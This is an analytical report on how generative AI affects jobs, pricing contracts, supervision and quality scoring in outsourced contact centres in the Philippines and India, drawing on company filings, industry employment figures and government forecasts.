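# Generative AI in Outsourced Contact Centres: Jobs, Supervision and Quality Control in the Philippines and India

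## How outsourced contact centres work and where AI enters

A contact centre answers a company's customers by telephone, chat, email and social media. Many companies pay another company, an outsourcer, to run theirs, in an industry called business process outsourcing (BPO). Much of the work happens in the Philippines and India, where many people speak English and wages are far lower than in the countries the customers call from. Generative AI, software that composes text or speech and usually runs on a large language model, can now do part of this work. It can draft replies, hold conversations, summarise calls and score how well they went.

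The American outsourcer Concentrix employed about 455,000 people in 74 countries in November 2025, more than half of them in Asia and the Pacific, according to its *2025 Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. TaskUs, a smaller outsourcer, has about 38,100 of its 65,500 people in the Philippines, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2025. Customer support brings in 56% of TaskUs' revenue, and most of the rest comes from content moderation and work on other companies' AI systems. Wages are the biggest cost for both companies, and a tool that saves working time can reduce that cost. Concentrix generally sets its prices by the going cost of labour in the country where the work is done, and TaskUs spends 66% of its revenue on payroll and related costs.

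### Who does what

The client is the company whose customers need help. It decides what a support agent may refund, which questions must go to a specialist and how long a customer should have to wait. Clients of the outsourcing company TaskUs typically also supply the data and systems used for the work, and they often dictate where it is done.

Support agents answer customers, usually in the client's name. First-line agents handle routine questions. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy*, an October 2025 document from the Indian government's policy think tank, lists order status, returns, refunds and delivery tracking as the typical questions in online retail, and says that support agents had to follow rigid scripts. First-line agents pass questions they cannot settle to a more experienced colleague or a superior, a step called escalation.

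A team leader, the first level of management at TaskUs, coaches a group of support agents and answers for their results. At Concentrix, supervisors give front-line staff continual feedback, often in real time. Quality assurance (QA) reviewers listen to recordings or read chats and mark them against a list of criteria.

Workforce planners are less visible but matter a good deal for employment. They forecast how many contacts will arrive and work out how many people must be on shift to handle them. They depend on the client's forecasts, which can be poor. TaskUs has at times hired too many people for a client's programme because of a bad forecast, and could not charge the client for the excess. Concentrix says that its profit margin erodes when staff are busy too little of the time, and that service gets worse and people quit when they are busy too much of it.

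### Measuring the work

Contact centres measure a great deal because their equipment records calls automatically. The telephone system logs who took each call, when, and whether it was transferred. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) points out that such records could in principle be used to reconstruct the detailed history of every call.

Four measures come up often. Handle time is the time a support agent spends on one contact, including writing notes afterwards. The customer rating is the score a customer gives in a short survey, which only some customers answer. A repeat contact occurs when a customer returns with the same problem within a set number of days, which suggests that the first contact didn't solve it. Resolutions per hour is the number of problems solved divided by the hours worked. It reflects both speed and success, provided there is an honest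 way to decide which problems count as solved.

Improving one of these measures can worsen another. Suppose a hundred customers each bring one problem. A team that takes 8 minutes per contact and sees ten customers come back once spends 880 minutes. A team that hurries, taking 7 minutes per contact, and sees thirty come back once spends 910. The second team has the shorter handle time but spends more time on the same hundred problems. For this reason, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, advises managers to read speed, ratings and repeat contacts together. An AI assistant there improved the first two but not the third.

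A team leader cannot tell from these numbers whether a support agent greeted the customer properly or acknowledged a complaint, so somebody has to examine the conversation. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes the traditional method, in which trained evaluators review typically under 5% of calls against a standard rubric. The feedback can be detailed, but the method is slow and expensive, and reviewers can be inconsistent or biased. The scores affect support agents' pay and promotion.

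### Where generative AI enters

AI most obviously enters before a human agent has seen the customer's question. A chatbot answers from the client's own information, while an AI agent can also carry out the task, such as issuing a refund. NITI Aayog describes chatbots that handle the bulk of first-line queries, with software that monitors the customer's mood and escalates the conversation to a person when needed. In late 2025 it expected voice versions soon. The industry had a hand in this account, since the trade association NASSCOM and the consultancy BCG were partners in the work and the Indian head of Teleperformance, another big outsourcer, sat on its expert council. But outsourcers' warnings to investors, where they have less reason to overstate what the technology can do, are consistent with it. TaskUs names its lower-skill "tier one" customer care as the work that automation puts at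 risk.

Once a conversation reaches a human support agent, an AI assistant can look up information and suggest a diagnosis or a reply, while the agent decides what to send. Concentrix's version, iX Hero, also transcribes and summarises conversations. Because note-taking is part of handle time, a tool that writes the notes can shorten handle time without changing what the customer hears.

Other tools work on the language itself. Accent conversion alters a support agent's speech before the customer hears it, and a feature of iX Hero adjusts speech patterns to make pronunciation clearer. Translation software lets support agents deal with customers whose language they do not speak. It is unclear whom these tools help. NITI Aayog sees an opportunity for Indian workers if accent is no longer a barrier, and it may be right. But the same software could also let clients send the work to countries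 with lower wages and less English, and the Philippines and India would then lose part of their appeal. Accent matters less in written work, and at TaskUs only 21% of customer-support revenue comes purely from voice.

In automated QA, a language model reads the transcript after the conversation, answers each question on the rubric with yes or no, and writes coaching notes for the support agent. It can do this for every conversation instead of a small sample, though it makes errors of its own.

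AI is also used in hiring and training. Software can interview applicants, and Concentrix offers a tool that produces training materials. Outsourcers must continually hire and train people to replace those who leave. At TaskUs, voluntary attrition among employees with more than 180 days' service was 26.6% in 2025.

It matters who installs these tools. An outsourcer can sell its own AI assistant as part of the service, or a client can put a chatbot on its website and send the outsourcer fewer contacts. Concentrix acknowledges that clients' own tools have already replaced some of its simpler services. Clients also face a risk. *AI-Enabled Outsourcing* (2026), a guide for buyers by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that they are increasingly likely to be locked in as outsourcers build proprietary AI tools and data environments into their services.

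### A staffing example

A planner would begin with the arithmetic below to estimate how much work a given tool removes. The figures are illustrative and do not come from a real contract.

If a client's customers make 120,000 contacts a month and each takes 8 minutes, handling them takes 16,000 hours. A full-time support agent spends perhaps 120 hours a month dealing with customers, after breaks, leave, training and waiting are subtracted, so the work requires about 133 agents.

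| Situation | Contacts for people | Minutes each | Hours | Support agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120,000 | 8 | 16,000 | 133 |
| 15% more contacts resolved per hour | 120,000 | about 7 | 13,900 | 116 |
| The same, with 15% more contacts | 138,000 | about 7 | 16,000 | 133 |
| Chatbot takes 30%, the rest are harder | 84,000 | 10 | 14,000 | 117 |

If the AI assistant raises the number of contacts resolved per hour by 15%, the same volume needs 116 people instead of 133. The fall is 13% rather than 15% because the planner divides by 1.15. If volume also grows by 15%, perhaps because the client wins customers or the outsourcer wins clients, the whole reduction disappears. Working out the change in employment therefore requires knowing the change in volume as well as the productivity gain.

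The chatbot handles 30% of the contacts but removes only 12.5% of the hours, because it takes the easy ones. The original mix averaged 8 minutes per contact and the remaining contacts average 10, so those the chatbot took must have averaged only 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Had it taken a random 30%, the hours would also have fallen by 30%, and 93 support agents would have been enough. The assumption that harder contacts remain is reasonable, because Concentrix reports that its voice and chat contacts are becoming more complex and that conversations are getting longer as simple ones move to self-service. The share of conversations a chatbot handles can therefore overstate the labour it saves by a factor of two or more.

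The calculation assumes that contacts arrive at a steady rate, but the rate varies. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) proposes staffing for the average workload plus a safety margin on the order of its square root. In a centre open day and night, 16,000 hours of work a month keeps about 22 support agents busy on average, which gives a margin of nearly 5. A centre with ten times the work would need a margin of about 15 on top of 222 agents, a much smaller proportion. When AI reduces the workload, the margin shrinks more slowly, so headcount should fall by a slightly smaller percentage than hours.

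A fall from 133 to 116 does not require dismissals either. If people left this team at the TaskUs rate and nobody replaced them, it would lose 17 in about six months. The first people affected would be those the outsourcer would otherwise have hired.

### Who keeps the saving

Whether an outsourcer wants faster support agents depends on its contract. TaskUs charges clients in five ways: time and materials, cost plus a margin, a price per unit, a fixed price, and outcomes. The most important distinction is whether the client pays for time, contacts or results.

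Payment for time is the most common pricing model, according to COPC's *What are the best contractual terms for a BPO payment model?*, a guide from an industry standards body. The client pays for each hour a support agent is logged in, including time spent waiting for customers. If the AI assistant in the example cuts the hours needed by 13% and the planner reduces the roster to match, the outsourcer's revenue falls by 13% and the client keeps the saving. If the roster stays the same, customers get through sooner and the client pays for more time that agents spend waiting. Payment per seat, a set monthly fee for each staffed position, has much the same effect, because the client saves only when it orders fewer seats. Under either model, the outsourcer has little financial reason to introduce the tool unless it can raise its hourly price or fears losing the client to a competitor that has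 one. The head of one outsourcing company, quoted in CX Today's *What Traditional Outsourcing Contracts Are Actually Costing You*, says that under hourly pay the outsourcer earns "whether the call worked or not". He was arguing for outcome-based contracts, but his point about the incentive seems right.

When the client pays per contact, the positions reverse. The outsourcer still bills for 120,000 contacts but pays for fewer hours, and it keeps the saving until the client negotiates a lower price. The client's chatbot, however, hurts the outsourcer, because billable contacts fall by 30% while the work falls by only 12.5%. The price per contact would have to rise by a quarter to cover the extra minutes per contact. The client also pays twice when a customer has to get in touch again about the same problem.

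Payment by result is meant to fix this. The client might pay for each problem resolved, or tie part of the fee to customer satisfaction or to a fall in the number of calls. The outsourcer then keeps what it saves through speed and bears the cost of failure. But in a theoretical analysis, *Call Center Outsourcing*, Ren and Zhou (2008) found that payment per call and payment per resolved call can both lead the outsourcer to hire the right number of people, yet both leave service quality below what would be best for the two companies together. A customer can Have a miserable experience even when the problem is resolved. In *Call Center Outsourcing Contracts Under Information Asymmetry*, Hasija, Pinker and Shumsky (2008) studied one large outsourcer's contracts and showed how combining hourly pay, pay per call and agreed service levels helps a client that cannot see how productive the workers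 are, a problem that AI may well make worse.

Morgan Lewis' *Outsourcing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports that companies increasingly tie payment to business outcomes. But according to Concentrix's accounts, about 99% of its revenue in the year to November 2025 came from staffing hours or transactions handled (it does not split the two), and performance bonuses and penalties generally make up less than 1%. TaskUs lists outcome-based billing but does not give its share. This evidence suggests that most of the work is still paid for by hours or transactions, so the older incentives remain.

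The client also holds the stronger position when volumes fall. Concentrix's clients can typically end a contract for any reason on 30 to 90 days' notice and might not guarantee a minimum volume, while Concentrix has to hire in advance for the volumes it expects. If a company runs its own contact centre and outsources only the overflow, the outsourcer would probably lose work first when contacts drop. TaskUs's largest client, which provides 26% of its revenue, is among the clients that have announced automation programmes with heavy spending on generative AI. TaskUs is helping with some of these programmes, which may raise its revenue in the near term but may eventually automate services it now sells.

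## The Philippines: employment since 2022 and the lowered targets for 2028

If AI reduces the number of support agents that clients need, the loss should eventually appear in the employment figures of the countries where those agents work. The Philippines is a good place to look because contact centres dominate its outsourcing industry and two trade associations publish regular figures. The IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP) covers the whole industry, known locally as IT-BPM, including software, healthcare administration, animation and back-office work. The Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines (CXAP), called the Contact Center Association until May 2026, covers only contact centres. News reports often confuse the two totals, which differ by more than 200,000 people.

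### Slower growth since 2022

| Year | IT-BPM workers | IT-BPM revenue | Revenue per worker | Contact centre workers | Contact centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 million | $32.5 billion | $20,700 | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.70 million | $35.5 billion | $20,900 | – | – |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | $38 billion | $21,000 | 1.62 million | $32 billion |
| 2025 | 1.90 million | $40 billion | $21,100 | 1.68 million | $33.9 billion |
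| 2026 (projected) | 1.96 million | $42.3 billion | $21,600 | 1.73 million | – |

The 2023 figures come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study, gives the industry's headcount and the contact centres' revenue for 2024. The industry totals for 2025 and 2026 are IBPAP's, as reported in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* (Zapanta). The 2022 levels and the 2024 industry revenue are calculated from the yearly growth rates in *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026). The contact-centre headcounts are CXAP's, as reported in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026), and the contact centres' 2025 revenue comes from The Manila Times.

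Employment has risen every year since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but by less each year. The industry added about 130,000 people in 2023, 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025, and IBPAP expects about 60,000 more in 2026. The growth rate fell from 8.2% to about 7%, then to 4.4%, with 3.6% expected for 2026. Contact centres accounted for about 60,000 of the 80,000 jobs added in 2025, and CXAP expects them to add about 50,000 in 2026.

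Contact centre jobs are hard to separate from other jobs in the industry. CXAP's segment officially includes "business process management", which can mean back-office work such as payroll. The World Bank's headcounts for the separate parts of the industry add up to about 2.2 million, some 400,000 more than its total, so some people must be counted in two categories.

Revenue per worker rose by only about 2% in the three years to 2025, before adjusting for inflation. This does not rule out productivity gains from AI. When clients pay by the hour, they keep the saving, so revenue per worker can stay flat even when agents solve more problems.

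### The targets for 2028

In 2022 IBPAP published a six-year plan under which the industry would employ 2.5 million people and earn $59 billion by 2028. In July 2026 it lowered both targets. IBPAP (2026) projects between 1.85 and 2.14 million workers and between $43.3 and $50.5 billion in revenue. The low end of the employment range is 50,000 jobs below the 2025 level.

| Target for 2028 | Workers | Yearly growth from 2025 | Revenue | Yearly growth from 2025 | Revenue per worker |
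|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of 2022 | 2.5 million | 9.6% | $59 billion | 14% | $23,600 |
| New range, top | 2.14 million | 4.0% | $50.5 billion | 8% | $23,600 |
| New range, bottom | 1.85 million | −0.9% | $43.3 billion | 2.7% | $23,400 |

The top of the range looks harder to reach from the level that IBPAP expects at the end of 2026. Employment would have to grow by 4.5% a year in 2027 and 2028, and revenue by more than 9%, so growth in both would have to speed up after slowing for several years. To end at the bottom of the range, the industry would have to lose about 110,000 jobs in those two years. In Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*, Emmanuel Lallana, a digital governance specialist at the University of the Philippines, cites one firm's projection of a larger loss, a net 300,000 jobs in five years.

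Zapanta reports that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, attributed the cut to AI, stiffer competition from countries such as South Africa, Egypt, Colombia and Vietnam, and geopolitical uncertainty, which has made clients slower to decide where to invest. American proposals to discourage offshoring may also be holding back expansion. All of these would reduce hiring, and the totals don't show the effect of each.

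The old target may also have been too high from the start. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan notes that the new best case requires growth close to last year's, whereas the original target would now require 9.6% a year. He regards the downgrade as partly a correction of ambitious expectations. IBPAP's history supports him. Its previous plan aimed for 1.8 million workers and $38.9 billion in revenue by 2022. After a recalculation by the consultancy Everest Group, it lowered those targets to 1.42 to 1.57 million workers and $29 to $32 billion. The industry finished 2022 at about the top of the reduced range. That revision, made before ChatGPT existed, cut the workers target by 13 to 21% and the revenue target by 18 to 25%. The 2026 cuts are similar, at 14 to 26% for workers and 14 to 27% for revenue.

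Still, the 2022 plan was defensible when IBPAP made it. Growing from 1.57 million workers to 2.5 million in six years required about 8.1% a year, and the industry grew 8.2% in 2023. Growth fell slightly short of that rate in 2024 and far short in 2025. At 8.1% a year, the industry would have had 2.14 million workers at the end of 2026, the number IBPAP now gives as its best case for 2028. Over-optimism can explain the high target but not why growth roughly halved between 2023 and 2025. AI is one possible cause of the slowdown, along with the competition and delayed investment that Madrid described.

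Madrid presented the new outlook as a shift "from capacity to capability", with revenue per worker becoming an important measure of success. But the top of the new range is $23,600 per worker, the same figure that IBPAP's 2022 plan implied for a larger industry.

Even the unchanged figure is demanding, because revenue per worker has been growing by less than 1% a year and would now have to grow by 3.5 to 4%. Moving people into better-paid specialities would not be enough. Contact centres earned about $20,200 per worker in 2025, and subtracting them from the industry totals leaves roughly $28,000 per worker for everything else. At those rates, the other work would have to grow from about 12% of employment to around 40% to raise the average to $23,400, which is hardly possible by 2028. Most of the increase would therefore have to come from higher revenue per worker within contact centres, through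 higher prices or contracts that let outsourcers keep some of the savings from AI.

### How researchers estimate exposure

Predictions that AI will shrink the industry usually start from estimates of exposure. Researchers break an occupation into the tasks or abilities it requires, rate how far AI can handle each one, and combine the ratings into a score. They then use a labour survey to count the people in each occupation.

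Cucio and Hennig used scores that other researchers had built in two stages. The exposure score starts from ten uses of AI, including reading comprehension, translation, speech recognition and video games. Survey respondents rated how relevant each use is to various human abilities. Those ratings were then weighted by how much each occupation depends on each ability, according to a US government database, to give one exposure score per occupation.

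A separate complementarity score estimates how likely AI is to support workers in a job rather than replace them. It reflects six features of the job, including how much responsibility, routine and communication it involves. Teachers and lawyers have high exposure and high complementarity. Customer service representatives and telemarketers are also highly exposed, but their complementarity is low.

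Cucio and Hennig matched these scores to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022, which covered about 80,000 employed people. They classed 36% of workers as highly exposed: 22% in occupations where AI would probably help and 14% in occupations where it might replace people. Outsourcing had the largest proportion of jobs at risk of any part of the service sector. However, 73% of the people in the survey category that includes call centres were "contact centre information clerks", so the category's result depends largely on the scores of one occupation.

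The line between high and low is the median occupation's score, so "highly exposed" means more exposed than most occupations. It does not measure the share of the work AI can do. Cucio and Hennig also warn that their analysis is a snapshot, because AI improves and workers retrain. The task data come from the United States, and if the same occupations involve more routine work in developing countries, as some research suggests, the estimates are probably too low.

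The International Labour Organization (ILO) sorts occupations into six categories of exposure, based on how far AI could automate or assist with their tasks. According to the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), 28.1% of Philippine workers are in occupations with more than minimal exposure, the second-highest share in Southeast Asia after Singapore. The highest category contains 3.9% of jobs held by adults aged 25 and over and 4.6% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 24. Clerical jobs are much more exposed than the average, with 93.7% in the exposed categories and 37.8% in the highest one, according to ILO specialists writing for the development website eTrade for all.

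Bjurman Bergman and Wang give an even higher figure, estimating that over 40% of Philippine employment consists of routine tasks that are vulnerable to automation. But their figure includes manual tasks, which a language model cannot do. They also find that the country's exposure score, adjusted for complementarity, is slightly higher than its income level would predict.

These percentages differ mainly because they measure different things, and none of them is a forecast. Cucio and Hennig note that a 2017 ILO study put 89% of the Philippine outsourcing workforce at high risk of automation, at that time from cloud computing and software that carries out fixed procedures. The industry kept growing. Generative AI can do far more than those tools could, so the earlier growth is no guarantee, but a high exposure score does not show when jobs will go or whether demand will replace them.

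### What the outsourcers report

The World Bank case study also includes a 2024–25 IBPAP survey of member companies that export digital services. About two-thirds of the companies were actively using AI. Asked about its effect on their workforce, 8% reported job losses and 13% job gains. Another 24% reported changes in the roles they needed, 26% a significant need for retraining, and 29% no shift.

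The survey suggests, with several caveats, that AI created jobs at more companies than it removed them from. The percentages count companies, so a small animation studio may count as much as Concentrix, which has about 100,000 employees in the Philippines. The five answers add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each company could give only one. If so, a company that cut some jobs and retrained everyone else might appear only under retraining. The trade association that ran the survey also has an interest in reassuring clients and recruits. The survey is about two years old, and AI has improved a lot since then.

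According to interviews for the same case study, contact centre companies expected AI to take over as many as half of their simple tasks and calls, such as password resets and changes to customer profiles, within three years. Some planned to cut their most basic jobs by up to 10% in 2025. Contact centres as a whole still added about 60,000 people that year. This total does not show whether the plans fell through or the companies cut basic jobs while hiring for harder work or for new clients.

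### Slok's case against displacement

*The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Philippine call centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million, according to Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok attributes the rise to the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In his view, AI makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies pay for more contacts and the industry needs more people.

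In a post of 23 August 2026, Slok (2026) argues that if AI were displacing office work on a large scale, the damage should appear first in the Philippines and India. Unemployment was near 5% in the Philippines and near 6% in India, both well below their 2021 levels. He concludes that there is no sign in the hard data of AI causing job losses in the most exposed economies.

He is right that the collapse many people feared has not happened. The industry employed about 330,000 more people at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022, and anyone who predicts rapid mass layoffs has to explain that growth. His explanation is also possible. The economist Emma Harrington, whom Rogelberg interviewed, compares the present with the time when eBay introduced an early translation tool, which raised international exports by 17.5%. AI that removes language barriers could likewise make it easier to buy labour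 from abroad.

But the employment figures do not establish the Jevons effect. Slok's 2 million is close to the total for all IT-BPM, not the 1.68 million in contact centres. More importantly, most of his ten-year rise came before ChatGPT, and growth has slowed since. Companies told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that software for summarising calls improves efficiency by about 10%, so work would have to grow by more than that before the tool added any jobs. The volume of customer contacts would be a better test than headcount, because it would show whether cheaper service brings in more work.

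Rising employment does not rule out displacement either, because the industry might have employed more people without AI. Nobody can observe that number, but the steady path to the 2022 target offers a crude substitute. If IBPAP's projection is correct, the industry will employ about 180,000 fewer people at the end of 2026 than that path implies. AI might account for much of that gap or almost none, since foreign competition and hesitant clients could also have produced it. AI may even have brought in work, in which case the gap would be larger without it. Slok's evidence is consistent with all of these possibilities.

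The national unemployment rate is even less sensitive to job losses in outsourcing, because IT-BPM provides only about 3.7% of Philippine jobs. In a labour force of roughly 50 million, the loss of 100,000 outsourcing jobs would raise unemployment by 0.2 percentage points even if nobody found other work. Many would take worse jobs or fewer hours, so they would not count as unemployed. Cucio and Hennig report that 10 to 15% of employed Filipinos already want more work.

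Starting from 2021 also makes the trend look better, because the pandemic had pushed unemployment up. Cucio and Hennig give a rate of 4.0% for April 2024, so a rate near 5% in mid-2026 is a rise, and "trending lower" describes the past two years poorly. Monthly rates fluctuate, though, and there is no particular reason to attribute this rise to AI.

### Entry-level hiring

When an outsourcer shrinks by not replacing workers who leave, it mostly hurts people looking for their first job. The Philippines produces about 850,000 graduates a year, according to The Manila Times, and contact centres are a common first employer for young people.

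High staff turnover makes a fall in recruitment hard to see in total employment. Suppose an industry loses a quarter of its 1.82 million workers each year, close to the rate at TaskUs. It has to hire 455,000 people to stay the same size and 535,000 to grow by 80,000. If only a fifth leave, it can grow by the same amount with 444,000 recruits. Total employment is the same in both cases, but there are 17% fewer openings when turnover is lower. AI could reduce hiring in this way by making people more likely to stay. Companies told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that fewer new recruits leave when they learn with AI-based training tools.

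Job advertisements provide the most direct evidence on Philippine hiring. Bjurman Bergman and Wang tracked online postings for enquiry clerks and contact centre information clerks, the two outsourcing occupations most in demand. By 2024, these postings had fallen to less than half their level in the last quarter of 2022. Postings for shop assistants, the comparison group, were higher than at the start of the period.

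The industry nonetheless grew by about 250,000 people over the same two years. Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, since an outsourcer can fill hundreds of places through one advertisement, or through referrals and job fairs. Late 2022 may also have been an unusually busy time for recruitment. The fall in postings could therefore reflect a real decline in openings, perhaps a large one, but it cannot show how many fewer people the industry hired or whether AI was the reason.

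Entry-level jobs also look vulnerable because they involve the calls that are easiest to automate. Many Philippine contact centres divide their jobs into three levels. Level 1 covers basic customer service, level 2 requires specialist knowledge of a client's business, and level 3 includes fraud prevention and other sensitive work. New recruits normally start at level 1. Companies already accept only about 15% of applicants, and that share may fall if the remaining calls demand more skill. Companies also have little incentive to train people for the higher levels, because competitors can then hire them away.

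Madrid's account of what has happened so far is more reassuring. IBPAP's members told him they had found other work for the entry-level employees affected by AI trials. This helps those employees, but each one who moves into a vacancy fills a place that might have gone to a new applicant.

"Jose", who had worked at a large outsourcing company for more than ten years, described this process in The Manila Times. He said the company began automating its reports on staff performance around 2022. It stopped hiring from outside and moved people between departments. By 2025 it had eliminated half of his department and recorded the losses as redundancies, with no mention of AI. Jose worked in reporting, not customer service, and one man's experience cannot show how common the practice is, but it does suggest that official redundancy records would miss some of the losses. They may also miss workers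 whom an employer keeps on its books without an assignment.

Evidence from abroad points weakly in the same direction. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of US payroll records, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had lagged behind that of their peers in less exposed ones, mainly because of weaker hiring. The researchers call their findings descriptive, not causal. The findings on customer support are also difficult to apply to the Philippines because some of the missing American jobs may have moved there. In Southeast Asia, the ILO found slower growth or falling employment among young workers in some highly exposed occupations and entry-level jobs. It did not find a marked rise in youth unemployment or in the share of young people outside work, education and training.

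The Manila Times reports that nobody has published employment figures by age for Philippine outsourcing. The national labour force survey could provide a first estimate, because it records age and its occupational codes identify contact centre clerks separately. Cucio and Hennig's sample from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, would be a convenient baseline. If these clerks are as common in it as outsourcing workers are in the workforce, the sample should contain around 1,700 of them, enough to detect a large fall in the proportion under 25 but not a small one.

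## India: an official forecast of 1.8 to 3.1 million customer service jobs

In its October 2025 roadmap, produced with BCG and NASSCOM, the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog estimates that 2 to 2.5 million Indians worked in customer service in 2023. It expects that number to fall to 1.8 million by 2031 if the country carries on as before, or to rise to up to 3.1 million if government, universities and industry act together. This range is much wider than the Philippine industry's forecast for 2028, which runs from a small loss of jobs to moderate growth.

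NITI Aayog extended these estimates beyond outsourcing to customer service staff in other sectors, so a call agent employed directly by a bank should count too. It forecasts the technology workforce separately.

| Workforce | 2023 | 2031 without action | 2031 with action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | up to 3.1 million |
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | up to 10 million |

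The technology forecast is better known. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), which Hiru News republished, describes the choice as 1.5 million tech jobs displaced or up to 4 million opportunities created. The 1.5 million is the fall from 7.5 to 6 million technology workers. The 4 million is harder to derive, because technology would gain at most 2.5 million jobs from its 2023 level and customer service at most 1.1 million. However, it equals the gap between the two technology forecasts, 6 and 10 million. If it was calculated that way, it is the difference between two possible outcomes rather than the number of new jobs.

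The customer service forecast starts from an imprecise count of jobs in 2023. Its low case of 1.8 million jobs means a loss of 200,000 if 2 million people worked in the field that year, and 700,000 if 2.5 million did.

### From work to worker to workforce

NITI Aayog first asks how AI changes the work, then how that affects each worker's job, and finally how many people an organisation needs at each level.

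The forecast divides customer service work into receiving, reviewing, and resolving or escalating a query, and predicts that AI will speed up all three steps. Besides first-line chatbots, it predicts the use of software that finds patterns in each day's queries and gives human agents live help.

NITI Aayog gives better evidence for this in software than in customer service. For software, it cites BCG's observations of more than 35 client pilots, which put the overall productivity gain at 10 to 20%, and as high as 50 to 60% for simple applications. For customer service, it describes an online retailer's contact centre in general terms and mentions an unnamed mid-sized outsourcer that was still "actively exploring" AI agents, with no before-and-after measurements for either. The expectation is still reasonable, and an AI assistant did make support agents faster in the Alibaba experiment mentioned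 earlier.

For the second step, NITI Aayog splits a job into tasks and judges which ones AI can do. Its example is Aman, a first-level IT support agent in Chennai who sorts tickets, sets up accounts, installs software and fixes connection problems. It concludes that AI can already replace such an agent "seamlessly", though Aman might find work in second- or third-level support. It also expects new jobs, such as a "sentiment intelligence analyst" who studies customers' emotions and helps train chatbots.

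AI can probably do much of Aman's work, but NITI Aayog reports no trial in which AI did the whole job. The word "seamlessly" is also hard to reconcile with NITI Aayog's remark that the payments company Klarna began rehiring people after relying on chatbots had lowered quality.

Aman's promotion is more doubtful because it requires an employer who needs more second-level agents. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, examined where call centre workers in middle-income countries go next. Of those who moved, only 10.8% reached technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay rose by 7 to 13%. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

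The third step turns jobs into headcount. NITI Aayog describes three possibilities: every level might shrink in proportion, only the first level might become more productive, or AI might take over most first-level work and leave a few people to supervise it. Consider a hypothetical team of 80 first-level agents and 20 specialists and managers. If AI lets everyone do 20% more, the same work needs 83 people. If only the first-level agents do 20% more, it needs 87. If AI takes over three-quarters of the first-level work and five people supervise it, 45 are enough. NITI Aayog does not say which pattern it assumed for its figure of 1.8 million.

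### What the 3.1 million depends on

The forecasts of 6 and 10 million technology workers roughly follow from NITI Aayog's assumptions that IT services revenue will grow by 3 to 9% a year and the price charged per full-time worker by 5 to 8%. Headcount is revenue divided by that price. After eight years, 3% revenue growth would leave between 5.1 and 6.9 million workers, depending on the price, while 9% growth with prices rising by 5% a year would produce 10.1 to 10.8 million.

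The discussion of customer service lists factors that would affect employment but does not give such rates. Higher productivity, competition from voicebot companies in the customers' countries, and economic and political instability would all reduce employment. Translation and accent software would increase it by letting Indian agents take work now done in or near the customers' countries.

The table shows how much the total workload would have to change to produce each forecast. It starts from 2.25 million people, the middle of the 2023 range. The productivity gains are illustrative, and the lowest is the top of BCG's overall range for software.

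| Rise in work done per person by 2031 | Change in total work at 1.8 million jobs | Change in total work at 3.1 million jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4% | +65% |
| 30% | +4% | +79% |
| 50% | +20% | +107% |

With a 30% gain, employment would drop to 1.8 million even though the amount of work would grow slightly. For employment to reach 3.1 million, the work done in India would have to grow by about 7.6% a year for eight years.

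NITI Aayog says leading outsourcers already report more jobs in India because work is moving there from onshore and nearshore centres. It names no companies and gives no numbers. Such jobs would also be transferred from workers elsewhere.

It is also unclear how the recommended policies would bring in this work. NITI Aayog proposes a national AI Talent Mission, with AI teaching in schools and universities, incentives for researchers to return, retraining, and shared data and computing power. These measures could well help software companies, but doctoral fellowships won't bring call-centre work from the United States to India. Training support agents to use AI would raise their productivity, which NITI Aayog lists as a threat to their jobs. Outsourcers can install translation software without a national mission. The 3.1 million figure therefore looks more like an estimate of the jobs that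 strong demand would create than of the policy's effect.

The people advising NITI Aayog had an interest in the outcome. Its expert council included the head of Teleperformance India and executives from IBM, Infosys, Tech Mahindra and LTIMindtree. The roadmap cites Teleperformance's account of hiring thousands of data annotators, AI trainers and safety testers as evidence that AI creates jobs. The companies could gain from the gloomy forecast as well, because it strengthens the case for public spending on training their workers.

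Even the forecast's low end of 1.8 million jobs, which is 10 to 28% below the 2023 level, may be too high. The investment bank Jefferies predicted in September 2025 that India's call centres would lose half their revenue to AI within five years, and other back-office work about 35%, according to *Artificial intelligence chatbots replacing India's call-centre workers* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in The Irish Times. If revenue per worker stayed the same, call centre employment would also halve.

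### Headcount and hiring since 2023

The closest employment figures cover business process management (BPM), the industry's newer name for business process outsourcing, which includes call centres, payroll and data handling. The industry employs 1.65 million people in India, according to The Irish Times. The staffing firm TeamLease Digital found that the workforce grew by 177,000 in 2021–22 and 130,000 in 2022–23, then by fewer than 17,000 in each of the next two years. Annual growth fell from about 9% to 1%.

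This puts India between NITI Aayog's two cases. If all customer service employment had grown by 1% in both years, it would then have to grow by 3.3 to 7.2% a year to reach 3.1 million. Contact centres may also have shrunk while payroll and data work grew, which the BPM total would not show.

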